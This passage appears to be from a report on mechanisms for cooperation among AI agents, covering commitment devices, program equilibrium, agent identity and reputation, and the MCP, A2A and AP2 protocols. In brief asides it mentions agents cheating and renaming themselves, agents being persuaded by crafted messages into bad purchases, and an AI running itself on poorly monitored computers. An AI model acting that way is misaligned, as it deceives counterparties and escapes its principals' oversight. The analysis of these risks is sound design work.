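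*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes how conditional promises can contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. If two shops each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the commitments. If one player commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome satisfies both commitments.

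Their solution is to make each promise depend on the other party's promise rather than on the resulting action. In the shop example, each advertisement would contain a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. If both shops post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450. This avoids the circularity because each rule depends only on what is already written down.

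Kalai and colleagues illustrate the same solution with a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. A spouse without a lawyer can choose either action in person. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs, hiring a flexible lawyer weakly dominates every other choice, for the same reason as using the mediator does. A spouse with a flexible lawyer gets 2 against another flexible lawyer, where any other choice gets 1 or less, and does at least as well as with any alternative against everyone else.

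### Programs that read each other

Players can make such promises directly with computer programs. Kalai and colleagues describe program equilibrium, a model that Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both do, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other player's program defects, so neither gains by switching.

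The program compares texts because two programs that each tried to predict the other by running it might never finish. But with text comparison, two otherwise identical cooperative programs will defect against each other if one has an extra space. A registry could reduce this problem by offering a short list of standard promises that are easy to recognise, as a flexible lawyer is in the divorce example.

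Schlegel and Sun add that program equilibrium works poorly when a player can't fully inspect the other's code, or when the code's owner can change it after the inspection. Both problems apply to AI agents. A counterparty can learn very little about what a language model will do by reading its weights, so binding a small program that controls the agent's money or data would probably make more sense than binding the model.

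Private information also makes cooperation harder, because an agent may not want to reveal what a dataset is worth to it until it knows that its partner will do the same. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* studies devices that reveal private information only if the other party's device meets certain conditions. It gives examples where conditional disclosure allows an efficient outcome but the ability to disclose unconditionally doesn't.

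### What already exists

Many conditional commitments are familiar from ordinary life. Kalai and colleagues mention legal contracts, which bind each side only if the other has signed, and shops that promise to match a competitor's price. Jackson and Wilkie mention employers that match their employees' donations to charity.

Assurance contracts are pledges that bind only if enough other people make them too. Crowdfunding sites use them when they collect money only if a project reaches its target. In the public goods game, suppose each of the three players pledges its unit on condition that the other two do the same. A player who withholds its pledge then gets 1 instead of 1.5, because the other pledges don't bind. But if two pledges were enough, each player would prefer to leave the pledging to the others, because a free rider would get 2 while the two contributors got 1 each.

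Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. They can hold digital money and release it when certain conditions are met, so they can already run simple escrow accounts and assurance contracts without a human escrow agent. A smart contract can easily check whether a payment has arrived on the same blockchain, but it needs an outside source to report whether a dataset is junk.

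Secure hardware can enforce some promises about data. Schlegel and Sun discuss trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer designed so that even its owner can't read or alter them. Outsiders can check cryptographically which program is running inside. This could help with a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified and that also arises in the dataset swap. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but after inspecting it the buyer already has it. Schlegel and Sun propose letting an AI agent examine the information inside the protected area and then forget it if the parties don't reach a deal. They cite a performance loss of no more than 7 percent on one generation of Nvidia chips. They also list several kinds of attack that have extracted information from protected areas, for example by measuring how long a computation takes.

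A general registry is still a proposal. It would let agents from different companies post promises about almost anything and find compatible promises from unfamiliar agents. Chan and colleagues list commitment devices among their research directions for agent infrastructure.

### One theorem for several mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers payment contracts, mediators and repeated play. Take any game with a finite number of players and actions, and any Nash equilibrium of it. Suppose some other combination of actions would make *every* player better off. The theorem states that each of these mechanisms has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which the players get those better payoffs. A subgame perfect equilibrium is one in which each player's plan remains a best response at every point in the game, including points that the players never expect to reach. This requirement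 excludes empty threats that a player would not want to carry out. For repeated play, the theorem also requires that another round be sufficiently likely after each one. (It covers one form of reputation system as well, under the same condition.)

The proof uses the same idea each time. All players follow the better plan, and if anyone departs from it, they fall back on the original equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the better plan is mutual cooperation and the fallback is mutual defection.

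With *repeated play*, both agents cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever. After each round, they play another with probability δ. Two cooperators get 2 per round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets 3 once and then 1 per round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is one half or more. Tewolde and colleagues used δ = 0.8 in their main experiments, so a game lasts five rounds on average, and an agent gets an average total of 10 by cooperating and 7 by defecting. The agents must not know which round will be the last, because they would defect in it and then have no reason to cooperate in the round before.

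With a *mediator*, the agents first propose rules and vote on them. Everyone proposes the same rule, which carries out the better plan if all agents delegate and the fallback if any don't. They vote only for that rule and delegate only if it wins. If one agent refuses to delegate, the others play the fallback. The fallback was already an equilibrium, so the agent that refused can't get more than its old payoff.

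Under a *contract*, each player who follows the plan collects a large payment from every other player. If the payment is larger than anything a player could gain by deviating, following the plan is strictly dominant. When everyone follows it, the payments cancel out and each player gets exactly the plan's original payoff. Players who foresee this will accept the contract.

The theorem establishes that a good equilibrium exists, but not that agents will reach it. Tewolde and colleagues stress that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all these mechanisms. If B rejects every contract and defects, A gains nothing by accepting one. If B won't delegate, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects. In repeated play, the best response to a partner that always defects is also to defect.

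However, the bad equilibrium is much more fragile under some mechanisms than others. With the mediator described above, A loses nothing by delegating if B does not, so even a tiny chance that B will also delegate makes delegating the better choice. In repeated play, an agent that cooperates in the first round against a defector loses a unit. If δ = 0.8 and B will either always defect or cooperate until A defects, A does better on average by starting with cooperation only if the probability that B has the cooperative strategy is above one quarter. The theorem applies equally to both mechanisms, but agents that are unsure of each other should find mediation easier, and Tewolde and colleagues found large differences between mechanisms in their experiments.

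### Threats and the race to commit

A device that makes promises binding can also make threats binding. Suppose A can flood B's servers with requests, which would cost A 0.2 units and B 1 unit, and A demands 0.6 units to refrain. Without a commitment device, B can ignore the demand, because once B has refused, A would only lose money by attacking. But if A has registered a binding commitment to attack unless B pays, B will pay 0.6 units to avoid losing 1. A never has to attack, and B is worse off than if the registry didn't exist.

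B could protect itself by registering a commitment never to pay. If A saw that commitment before threatening B, it would have no reason to make the threat. Whoever commits first wins, so both have reason to hurry. If both commit before seeing the other's entry, A carries out the attack and both lose.

An agent can also gain by committing first without threatening an attack. Suppose A registers this offer before B has posted anything: if B commits to sending real data, A will send real data with probability 60 percent and junk with probability 40 percent. Otherwise A will send junk. If B accepts, A gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 on average, and B gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2. B would get only 1 by refusing, so it accepts. The agents cooperate more than they would without the registry, but A takes most of the gain, and their combined payoff is 3.6 instead of 4.

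This is an instance of a folk theorem proved by Kalai and colleagues. For any two-player game, a single set of voluntary commitment devices has equilibria that produce every feasible pair of average payoffs in which each player gets at least what it could secure alone. In the dataset swap, each agent can secure 1, so the equilibria include the fair outcome of 2 each, but also 2.4 and 1.2, and 1 each. Average payoffs such as 2.4 are possible because the devices may include a joint lottery that neither player can rig. A rich set of commitment devices therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine how the agents will divide the gains.

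They may then fail to agree on any division. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* gives the example of two countries that leave a dispute to their representatives. Even if the representatives are brilliant strategists, they may not settle on the same equilibrium, and the countries may go to war.

One reply is to limit what agents may register. A registry could reject any commitment that would leave the other party worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. This rule would exclude the threat to flood B's servers, but it would still allow the 60 percent offer, which leaves B slightly better off than no deal. The registry can't ban every penalty, because the honest version of the swap also depends on the threat "otherwise I will send junk." Jackson and Wilkie's work offers some support for limits. In earlier models of public goods, outcomes were efficient because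 players could pay only in proportion to what others contributed, and that result no longer held once Jackson and Wilkie allowed a wider range of promises. But a registry can only restrict its own entries, and an agent that wants to make a threat may be able to bind itself somewhere else.

Another reply is to have everyone commit at the same moment, for example by submitting sealed promises that the registry opens together. This removes the advantage of posting first but doesn't guarantee a fair result. Players in the model of Kalai and colleagues already choose their devices simultaneously, and the lopsided outcomes are still equilibria. Sealed promises can also be incompatible, leaving both agents with nothing. Taking turns may work better in some cases. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that efficient outcomes of a certain type survive more often when two players take turns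 offering payments than when they make offers simultaneously.

The designer of a registry can do more by choosing the whole procedure. *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018) proves that a suitable commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. This guarantee is stronger than the folk theorem's because it excludes wasteful outcomes such as mutual defection. But a Pareto-efficient outcome can still be very unequal. The split of 2.4 and 1.2 is Pareto efficient because B can't get more unless A gets less.

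Consent is the most useful protection of the three. Payment contracts require acceptance, delegation to a mediator is optional, and Kalai and colleagues require that each player can play the original game without committing to anything. An agent that refuses a bad contract in the dataset swap can still get 1. However, consent doesn't stop threats, because A needs nobody's permission to bind itself to an attack. Consent also protects only the parties to an agreement. Jackson and Wilkie show that two firms that would otherwise compete their profits down to zero can sustain a monopoly price if each promises that, if it undercuts that price, it will pay its rival half the monopoly profit. Both firms would willingly agree to this, but their customers would pay higher prices.

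## Agent identity, certification and reputation

Deposits, contracts and registered promises must all be tied to an identifiable party. If an agent can break a promise and return under another name, its bad record stays with the old name, and its victim may never find out whom to pursue.

### Binding, certificates and IDs

Chan and colleagues distinguish three things that people often group together as "identity". *Identity binding* establishes who a person or company is and links that identity to an agent or its actions. *Certification* means making, checking and withdrawing claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without human approval, or how it handles confidential data. An *agent ID* is a record for one agent instance that contains at least a unique identifier, and may also include certificates and a link to the person or company the agent acts for.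 An agent can have one of these without the others. For example, a hobbyist's agent might have a unique identifier but no known owner, and a company might be accountable for an agent that nobody has tested.

The dataset swap shows how they fit together. The version below follows a proposal (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026) from a workshop that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University held in August 2026. Twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies discussed the proposal there.

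Before any trade, A's principal registers the agent with a third-party registry, which issues a pseudonymous identifier that the registry can trace to the principal. This link is the identity binding. The principal also files an "agent profile", which names the principal, sets out what the agent may do and who approved it, and includes a bill of materials listing the underlying model, the agent's provider and the evaluations it has undergone. Because the profile's claims could be false, an auditor might examine the agent and sign a certificate stating, for instance, that it deletes confidential material when a negotiation fails.

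A's agent then presents its ID to B, and B decides how much to check. B might ignore identity for a trivial swap, confirm only that the identifier exists, or query parts of the profile. B also needs to know that the ID belongs to the agent presenting it. Ordinary access tokens don't establish this. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency, warns that anyone who gets hold of one can use it, and recommends protocols that also make the sender prove it holds a secret key.

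Suppose the auditor learns a week later that the agent now has a tool that copies everything it reads. The auditor revokes the certificate, but the ID stays valid and the principal still answers for the datasets already sent. If a thief steals the agent's key, the registry has to cancel the ID. If the principal wants the agent to stop trading, it withdraws the agent's authority. B learns of these changes only if it checks again, which is a good reason for credentials to expire quickly. Chan and colleagues leave open when a certificate should lapse, but they note that claims about an agent's future behaviour may go out of date as it keeps operating.

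B never has to learn the principal's name. If the dataset is junk, B can ask the registry to trace the agent. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive details and release them only through due process.

The certifier is probably the part of a certification scheme most likely to fail. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites and often did none of the checking it advertised. One study they cite found that websites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it. A bad certifier especially attracts customers who need a certificate they haven't earned. Testing the goods directly is safer than relying on a certificate when B can do it, for example by running a piece of code before accepting it.

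### What a lasting name is worth

An ID doesn't change the payoffs of a single swap. It matters because later partners can look up what its holder did before.

When the same two agents keep meeting, permanent punishment sustains cooperation as long as δ, the probability of another round, is at least one half. The same condition applies when partners change, provided that each new partner can see the record attached to an agent's name and always defects against a name that has ever defected. At δ = 0.8, an agent can expect four more rounds, so defecting would gain it 1 unit now and lose it an expected 4 units later.

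Now let the defector take a new name for *c* units at the start of the next round, and suppose that partners trust a new name at once. The four lost units vanish. The defector pays only *c*, and only if another round takes place, so defecting costs δ*c* on average. Cooperation now also requires

δ*c* ≥ 1, or *c* ≥ 1/δ.

At δ = 0.8, a new name must cost at least 1.25 units to remove the gain from cheating. An honest agent averages 10 units over the whole game. If names cost 0.5, an agent that cheats in every round and renames itself each time averages 3 + 4 × 2.5 = 13. If names cost 1.25, it averages 3 + 4 × 1.75 = 10, the same as the honest agent. Longer games hardly help, because the minimum price never falls below 1 however close δ gets to 1, so even a very patient agent does better by cheating when names are free.

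### Cheap pseudonyms

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this problem for early internet communities, where users could get a new name with a few keystrokes. Their prisoner's dilemma is the one used here, with 1 subtracted from every payoff. In each period, players meet in random pairs and can see the full public record of each other's identifiers. A fraction α of the players then leaves and is replaced by the same number of newcomers. Nobody can tell a real newcomer from a cheat who has returned under a new identifier.

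Even so, cooperation can in theory survive if everyone agrees to defect forever as soon as anybody defects anywhere. But then a single mistake or one vandal would end all cooperation, so Friedman and Resnick looked for conventions that survive occasional mistakes. In the one they found, newcomers owe "dues": they cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them and keep the proceeds.

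Take α = 0.2, so that a player stays for another round with probability 0.8, and ignore the small effect of mistakes. Their formula then has established players cheating newcomers about 69 percent of the time. Starting again under a new name costs a player 2 units if it meets an established player who cheats it. If it meets another newcomer, it misses the 1 unit it could have taken as an established player. On average that comes to

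0.694 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) = 1.25 units.

Newcomers lose as much as before, but through bad treatment instead of a payment. They recover part of the loss later by collecting dues from others. The average payoff falls from 2 units per round to about 1.89, so a great deal of cooperation is still possible when names are easy to replace. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better. *Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011) finds a similar trade-off in a model with an explicit cost of changing names. Giving newcomers the best reputation produces the highest welfare but protects less well against cheats who rejoin under new names.

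Friedman and Resnick give milder examples of dues. An eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, but send them to an established buyer immediately. When people traded cards for the game Magic, whoever had no reputation sent their card first. An unknown agent in the dataset swap could also send first. However, the calculations assume accurate records and players who respond to incentives, and Tewolde and colleagues measured only a weak effect of reputation on language models.

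### Whose reputation is it?

A human trader has one body and one history, but Hadfield and colleagues point out that AI agents can be cloned, forked into separate versions or merged with other agents. They also say an ID system should be able to cover agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

Copies make cheating under a single name more profitable. Suppose an owner runs 100 copies of a reputable agent under one name. All 100 can defect in the same round, before any victim can complain, and gain 100 units in total. If a new name for the whole fleet costs *c*, deterrence requires δ*c* ≥ 100, so at δ = 0.8 the name must cost 125 units, compared with 1.25 for a single copy. A flat fee per name therefore deters this only if the registry also limits how many deals can run under each name at once.

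Giving every copy of an agent its own name solves the pricing problem, but each copy would then have to pay dues like any newcomer. It might be better to give copies separate IDs that link to a common origin, so that they share the benefit of a good record and the damage from a bad one. Chan and colleagues suggest such links for sub-agents, the helpers that an agent creates to do parts of a task. They note that OAuth tokens, which many online services use to grant software limited access to an account, can't provide these links. Merged agents are harder to handle, because if one parent has a clean record and the other has cheated, letting the merged agent keep only the clean record would give cheaters an easy way to escape their past.

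An agent's record can help partners predict what it will do, and it can also deter its owner from cheating. After a *model swap* behind a stable ID, the record is much less useful for prediction, but it can still deter because the owner loses future business if the new model cheats. (Friedman and Resnick's model is about deterrence, and they explicitly set aside reputation as a sign of skill.) The owner's reputation for honesty therefore survives the swap, but a reputation for competence applies only to a particular combination of model, memory and tools. Partners could learn of the change from an up-to-date bill of materials, and a certificate based on tests of the old model should lapse when that model is replaced. Deterrence fails if the owner is about to leave the market. Friedman and Resnick assume that players don't choose when to leave, because otherwise they would have reason to defect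 just before going.

An owner with many agents can have them trade with one another to build up excellent records, then use them to cheat outsiders. This is a form of Sybil attack, in which one person creates many false identities to undermine a network. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by streaming synthetically generated music through fake accounts. If reputation attaches to the owner, partners can give less weight to trades between agents with the same owner. This works well when owners are individuals, but a person can set up several companies, so a new identity costs roughly as much as a new shell company. That cost would deter someone from cheating on a small dataset but not from a fraud worth millions.

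Some agents may have no known owner, perhaps because the owner is hiding. Hadfield and colleagues also consider it possible that an AI without a human principal may try to run itself on poorly monitored computers. In either case, any reputation belongs to whoever controls the identifier's secret key. The agent could still earn trust by paying dues, since dues don't depend on knowing who anyone is. But a victim would have nobody to sue, so a careful partner would keep each deal small enough that the agent could never gain more by cheating than it would lose by abandoning its identifier.

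### Identity schemes in late 2026

Payment companies seem to be furthest along. Andrew Shikiar runs the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that works on replacing passwords. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay platform already supports purchases by AI in travel, retail and financial planning. He also cites Visa data showing that agent-initiated transactions went from pilots to deployment within a year. He wants every agent to have a durable identity, limits set by a person, and a way for that person to withdraw permission. Shikiar has an obvious interest in new standards, but NIST's account of what is missing agrees with his. NIST describes FIDO's work on credentials that tie agents to their users as still in its early phases.

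These schemes mainly help a shop or bank confirm that a customer approved a purchase. They do less to help one agent judge whether another will deliver.

"Know Your Agent" is a broader label for such checks, modelled on the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, divides the work into two parts. When an agent declares itself, the service checks who runs it and what its user has allowed. Whether or not the agent declares itself, the service also limits what it can do, using spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the user, receipts and ways to undo a mistake. Loosemore considers the second part essential because an agent working inside its user's browser may send the same cookies and device signals as the user. Many people make this problem worse by giving agents the users' own passwords, and NIST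 expects them to continue until the secure method is also easy.

An ID scheme covers only agents that identify themselves. This is a bigger problem for a shop, which can't turn away every customer without an agent ID, than for a marketplace where only agents trade. Chan and colleagues note that such a marketplace could require IDs from everyone.

Common standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre was still asking how companies might identify agents and what information an ID needs, in its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE, 2026). In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, described a gap between the detailed control that people and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place.

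The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took up these questions at its San Francisco meeting in November. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that a joint session of two working groups discussed how existing OAuth identifiers fail to clearly distinguish a piece of software from one running instance of it. The same distinction determines whose record a copy should carry. Another session, called AUDIT, dealt with tracing what agents do on somebody's behalf. The IETF agenda describes it as a preliminary meeting on the scope and charter of possible work, and the session's rules excluded presentations of draft solutions.

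There are many drafts elsewhere. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) found two independent proposals for agent authorisation that are both called AAuth, one of which extends OAuth, and a separate IETF effort called the AI Identity Management System. She cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) that discussion in a working group doesn't make a proposal a standard. Most of this work concerns how a service recognises an agent and its permissions. Shared records of how agents have treated their partners, which the repeated game depends on, appear to get much less attention.

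Hadfield and colleagues argue that their registration scheme could start with voluntary adoption by industry, using existing and proposed standards, and would need neither new legislation nor a new government body. That makes it easier to begin, but cheats have little reason to volunteer. The scheme would become effective only when enough honest partners refused to make valuable deals with unregistered agents.

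### Privacy and exclusion

Identifying an agent may expose its user. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. This request reveals much more than a list of the airline websites they visited would. Services that can match identifiers could piece together a detailed picture of a person's plans. Chan and colleagues add that reduced anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowing, and that attackers could use leaked ID records to find valuable targets.

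One reply is to ask for identification only where the stakes justify it. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to needing an ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Another is to hide the name but keep accountability. Makridis (2026) similarly argues in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* that digital credentials can separate authentication from public identification.

Reputation depends heavily on the details of such a system. The August workshop proposed "pairwise" identifiers, which in existing identity standards usually means that an agent has a different identifier for each partner. B and C then can't combine what they know about A's business, but they also can't discover that the same agent cheated them both unless the registry keeps a common record. That record would give the registry a lot of information about everybody's dealings.

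Friedman and Resnick suggest giving each person one permanent pseudonym per "arena", such as a single marketplace. They explain the cryptography by analogy. A user writes a chosen pseudonym on paper, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside. An intermediary checks that this user has never had a pseudonym for that arena, then signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the paper inside. The intermediary knows that the user has a pseudonym but not which one. It could guess by watching for the next new name to appear, so users should wait a random time before using theirs. Partners in the arena can share complaints, and a cheat can't get a second pseudonym without borrowing somebody else's identity.

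However, nobody can trace such a pseudonym to a person, so it supports reputation but not lawsuits. The workshop's registry allows lawsuits but requires everyone to be identified. Untraceable identities seem better suited to small, frequent trades, and traceable ones to large one-off deals, where the threat of losing future business is weakest because there may be none.

An identity system may also exclude some participants, especially if it relies on fees. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, a tenth of the players leave each round, and rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. To stop a rich player from cheating for a gain of 1, a new name has to cost about 111 units, since 0.9 × 0.01 × 111 ≈ 1. For a poor player, a lifetime of cooperation is worth only 10 units more than a lifetime of mutual defection, so a fee high enough to deter rich cheaters would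 keep out all poor players.

A free pseudonym that nobody can replace avoids this, although it still excludes people who can't prove their legal identity. Users also can't escape their mistakes by starting again, which could be harsh when the mistake was a software error. But permanent names also allow short punishments. In Friedman and Resnick's model, partners only need to defect against a cheat for one round before forgiving it. With a 0.8 chance of another round, the cheat can expect to lose 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units, more than the 1 unit it gained.

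## Protocols for communication and payment

An agent with a good record still has to find a partner, explain what it wants and pay for it. An interaction protocol is a set of rules for doing this that both sides adopt in advance. It can specify where agents publish descriptions of themselves, what form their messages take, which stages a task goes through, how an agent proves that it may spend its principal's money, and what records remain afterwards. Without a shared protocol, engineers have to write custom code for each pair of systems, which means 190 connections for twenty companies whose agents all deal with one another. With a shared protocol, each company connects its own agent once.

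Three open protocols cover much of what agents need for communication and payment. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, Agent2Agent (A2A) connects it to other agents, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets it show that a person has authorised a payment.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives tools such as search engines, databases and stock systems a common interface. In its *Architecture* (2026), servers offer tools, and the host, which is the application containing the AI model, runs a client for each server it uses. The agent can ask a server for a list of its tools and the inputs they accept, then call one by name.

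The current version, dated 28 July 2026, made the protocol stateless, so every request now carries all the information a server needs to process it. Previously, a client had to open a session first, which tied it to one copy of the server. A shop still has to keep track of what is in a customer's basket. The Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) gives the example of a tool called "create_basket" that returns an identifier, which the model then includes when it calls "add_item". The maintainers found this often worked better than hidden session data, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another.

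A server can also ask the user a question, such as whether to delete three files, but only while processing a request, so every question traces back to something the user or the agent started. The protocol's main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to its maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### Agent2Agent

A company can describe its stock system in full to the agents that use it, but it may not want to reveal how its own agent works. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that A2A therefore treats the other agent as opaque. A client can't see that agent's tools, memory, model or plans, and has only four kinds of object to work with:

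- An **Agent Card** is a file at a fixed web address that describes who the agent is, what it can do, how to reach it and how to log in.
- A **message** contains text, files or structured data.
- A **task** is a unit of work with its own identifier, history and current state.
- An **artifact** is something the task produced, such as a report.

A task starts as "submitted" and then becomes "working". It may pause because the agent needs more input or authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If a client sends a message to a task that has already ended, it gets an error with a specific name. It also gets a named error if it uses a version of A2A that the other agent doesn't support, so the two agents don't carry on and misread each other. The client can follow a long task by asking for its state repeatedly, keeping a connection open, or registering an address for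 notifications.

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. IBM merged its own competing protocol into A2A in August. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026 and added signed Agent Cards, which let a client check cryptographically who published a card. MuleSoft was still building on that version in November (*A2A Connector Release Notes*, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted A2A since 17 August 2026 and also hosts MCP. According to its *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back A2A, and Huawei uses it between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps.

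### The Agent Payments Protocol

AP2 authorises payments with *mandates*, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A Checkout Mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy particular items, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Each contains a hash, which is a short code computed from the seller's signed offer. Changing the offer changes the hash, so an agent can't use approval for one offer to accept another.

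If the principal is present, they see the final offer and sign the mandates themselves. Otherwise, they sign *open* mandates in advance, which limit what the agent may buy. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs *closed* mandates for that purchase and presents them with the open ones.

AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The screen where the principal reads and approves a mandate must not depend on a language model, and every check on a mandate must run in deterministic code. This is sensible because a clever message may persuade an agent to make a bad purchase, but it can't change whether a signature is valid.

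Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, writes that fraud investigators and regulators need to know what the user authorised, what the agent could do and whether the transaction stayed within those limits. Mandates and receipts can supply this information. Google has donated AP2 to the alliance, which announced in April that its working groups would draw on both AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent system (FIDO Alliance, 2026). AP2 isn't yet a finished FIDO standard. *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both contributions as a foundation that the alliance will evaluate and develop further.

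AP2 also has rivals. EMVCo, the technical body that sets chip card specifications, has released a draft framework for agent payments. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants not to wait for one protocol to become the standard, because that probably won't happen. Merchants may therefore have to support several.

### One purchase through all three protocols

Suppose a principal wants last year's rainfall data for Kenya, will pay at most $50, and doesn't want to approve the final purchase in person. The three protocols could handle it like this:

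1. **Permission (AP2).** The shopping agent drafts open mandates that specify the data, the $50 limit and an expiry time. The principal reads them on a trusted screen and signs. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
2. **Discovery (A2A).** The agent fetches a seller's Agent Card, which lists weather data among the things the seller's agent can supply.
3. **Request (A2A).** The shopping agent sends a message describing the data, and the seller's agent opens a task. It pauses the task to ask whether the buyer wants daily or monthly figures, and continues once it has an answer.
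4. **Basket (MCP).** The seller's agent calls its own company's stock system, creates a basket and adds the dataset.
5. **Offer (AP2).** The seller signs an offer of the dataset for $45.
6. **Acceptance (AP2).** The shopping agent signs closed mandates that contain the hash of this offer.
7. **Payment (AP2).** The company that holds the principal's card details checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential. The seller checks the Checkout Mandate, and its payment processor takes the $45.
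8. **Delivery and records (A2A and AP2).** The seller's agent attaches the dataset to the task as an artifact and marks the task completed. The seller and its payment processor issue signed receipts.

If the seller had asked for $60, the card company would have refused the payment, however persuasively the seller's agent had argued for that price. Under AP2, agents should also disclose only the limits that a particular check requires. If the $50 limit is in the Payment Mandate, the seller may never see it, which is useful because a seller that knew the limit might charge the full $50.

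### What the protocols prevent

MCP and A2A largely solve the problem of incompatible formats but are less effective against misunderstanding. Task states show whether an agent is working, waiting for an answer or refusing the job, but two agents can still exchange valid messages about "recent data" when one means last week and the other means last year.

AP2 protects well against spending beyond a principal's limits, but an agent can still waste money within them. The shopping agent also drafts the mandates, so the principal has to catch any misunderstanding of the request before signing. Version 0.2 doesn't cover one shopping agent passing its authority to another. It forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, because otherwise the agent could approve several purchases with one permission. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and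 AP2's designers don't trust the agent, so it seems to give firm protection only if the companies checking mandates also track which ones an agent has used.

Suppose the seller sends junk instead of rainfall data. All the signatures are valid, the price is within the limit, and the seller's agent has set the task's state to "completed". The buyer's signed evidence of what the seller offered would help it dispute the payment, but nothing in the exchange made honest delivery more profitable than sending junk. In the trust game's terms, the protocols make it easier for the investor to hand over money without giving the trustee a new reason to share the returns.

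The protocols can support mechanisms that give agents a reason to cooperate. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit for a mandate, so a principal could in theory allow payments only to an escrow service. Two agents could also use A2A messages to agree on a payment contract. Someone would still have to run the escrow service or enforce the contract.

### An experiment with free communication

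*More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested how well agents cooperate when communication works perfectly and helping has no downside for the helper. Ten copies of one model worked for 20 rounds in a simulated company. Each agent started with a different share of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Every agent always had two tasks, each of which required four pieces and earned $10,000 when submitted.

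A public directory showed who held each piece of information. Agents could send unlimited messages for free, and an agent that shared a piece kept its own copy. Every agent was prompted to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate. An agent gains nothing by withholding information, so this isn't a social dilemma, but apart from the instruction it has no personal reason to share.

The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. An agent requests pieces in one round and can submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each should complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy completed 204 on average, slightly more because the information gradually spread, and Yadav and colleagues used that figure as the attainable output.

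The study tested eight models from 2025, running each five times. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of the attainable output, while o3-mini, a weaker model, reached 50 percent. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79 percent. Stronger models have appeared since, so these percentages may not apply to current agents. The results also don't establish that more capable models cooperate less, despite the paper's title. The correlation between general capability and output was 0.16, and with only eight models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

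### Separating unwillingness from inability

A low total could mean that agents refused to share or that they were bad at the job. To find out which, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system requested every missing piece for the agents, so a model willing to share should do well even if it is poor at asking. The agents only had to answer requests and submit finished tasks. In another version, the system truthfully answered every request, and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit. Unwillingness to share should not stop a capable model from doing well in this version.

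They also tested two remedies in the original game. One explicitly instructed agents to request, send and submit according to the best policy. The other paid agents a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece they shared. The table gives all results as percentages of the attainable output.

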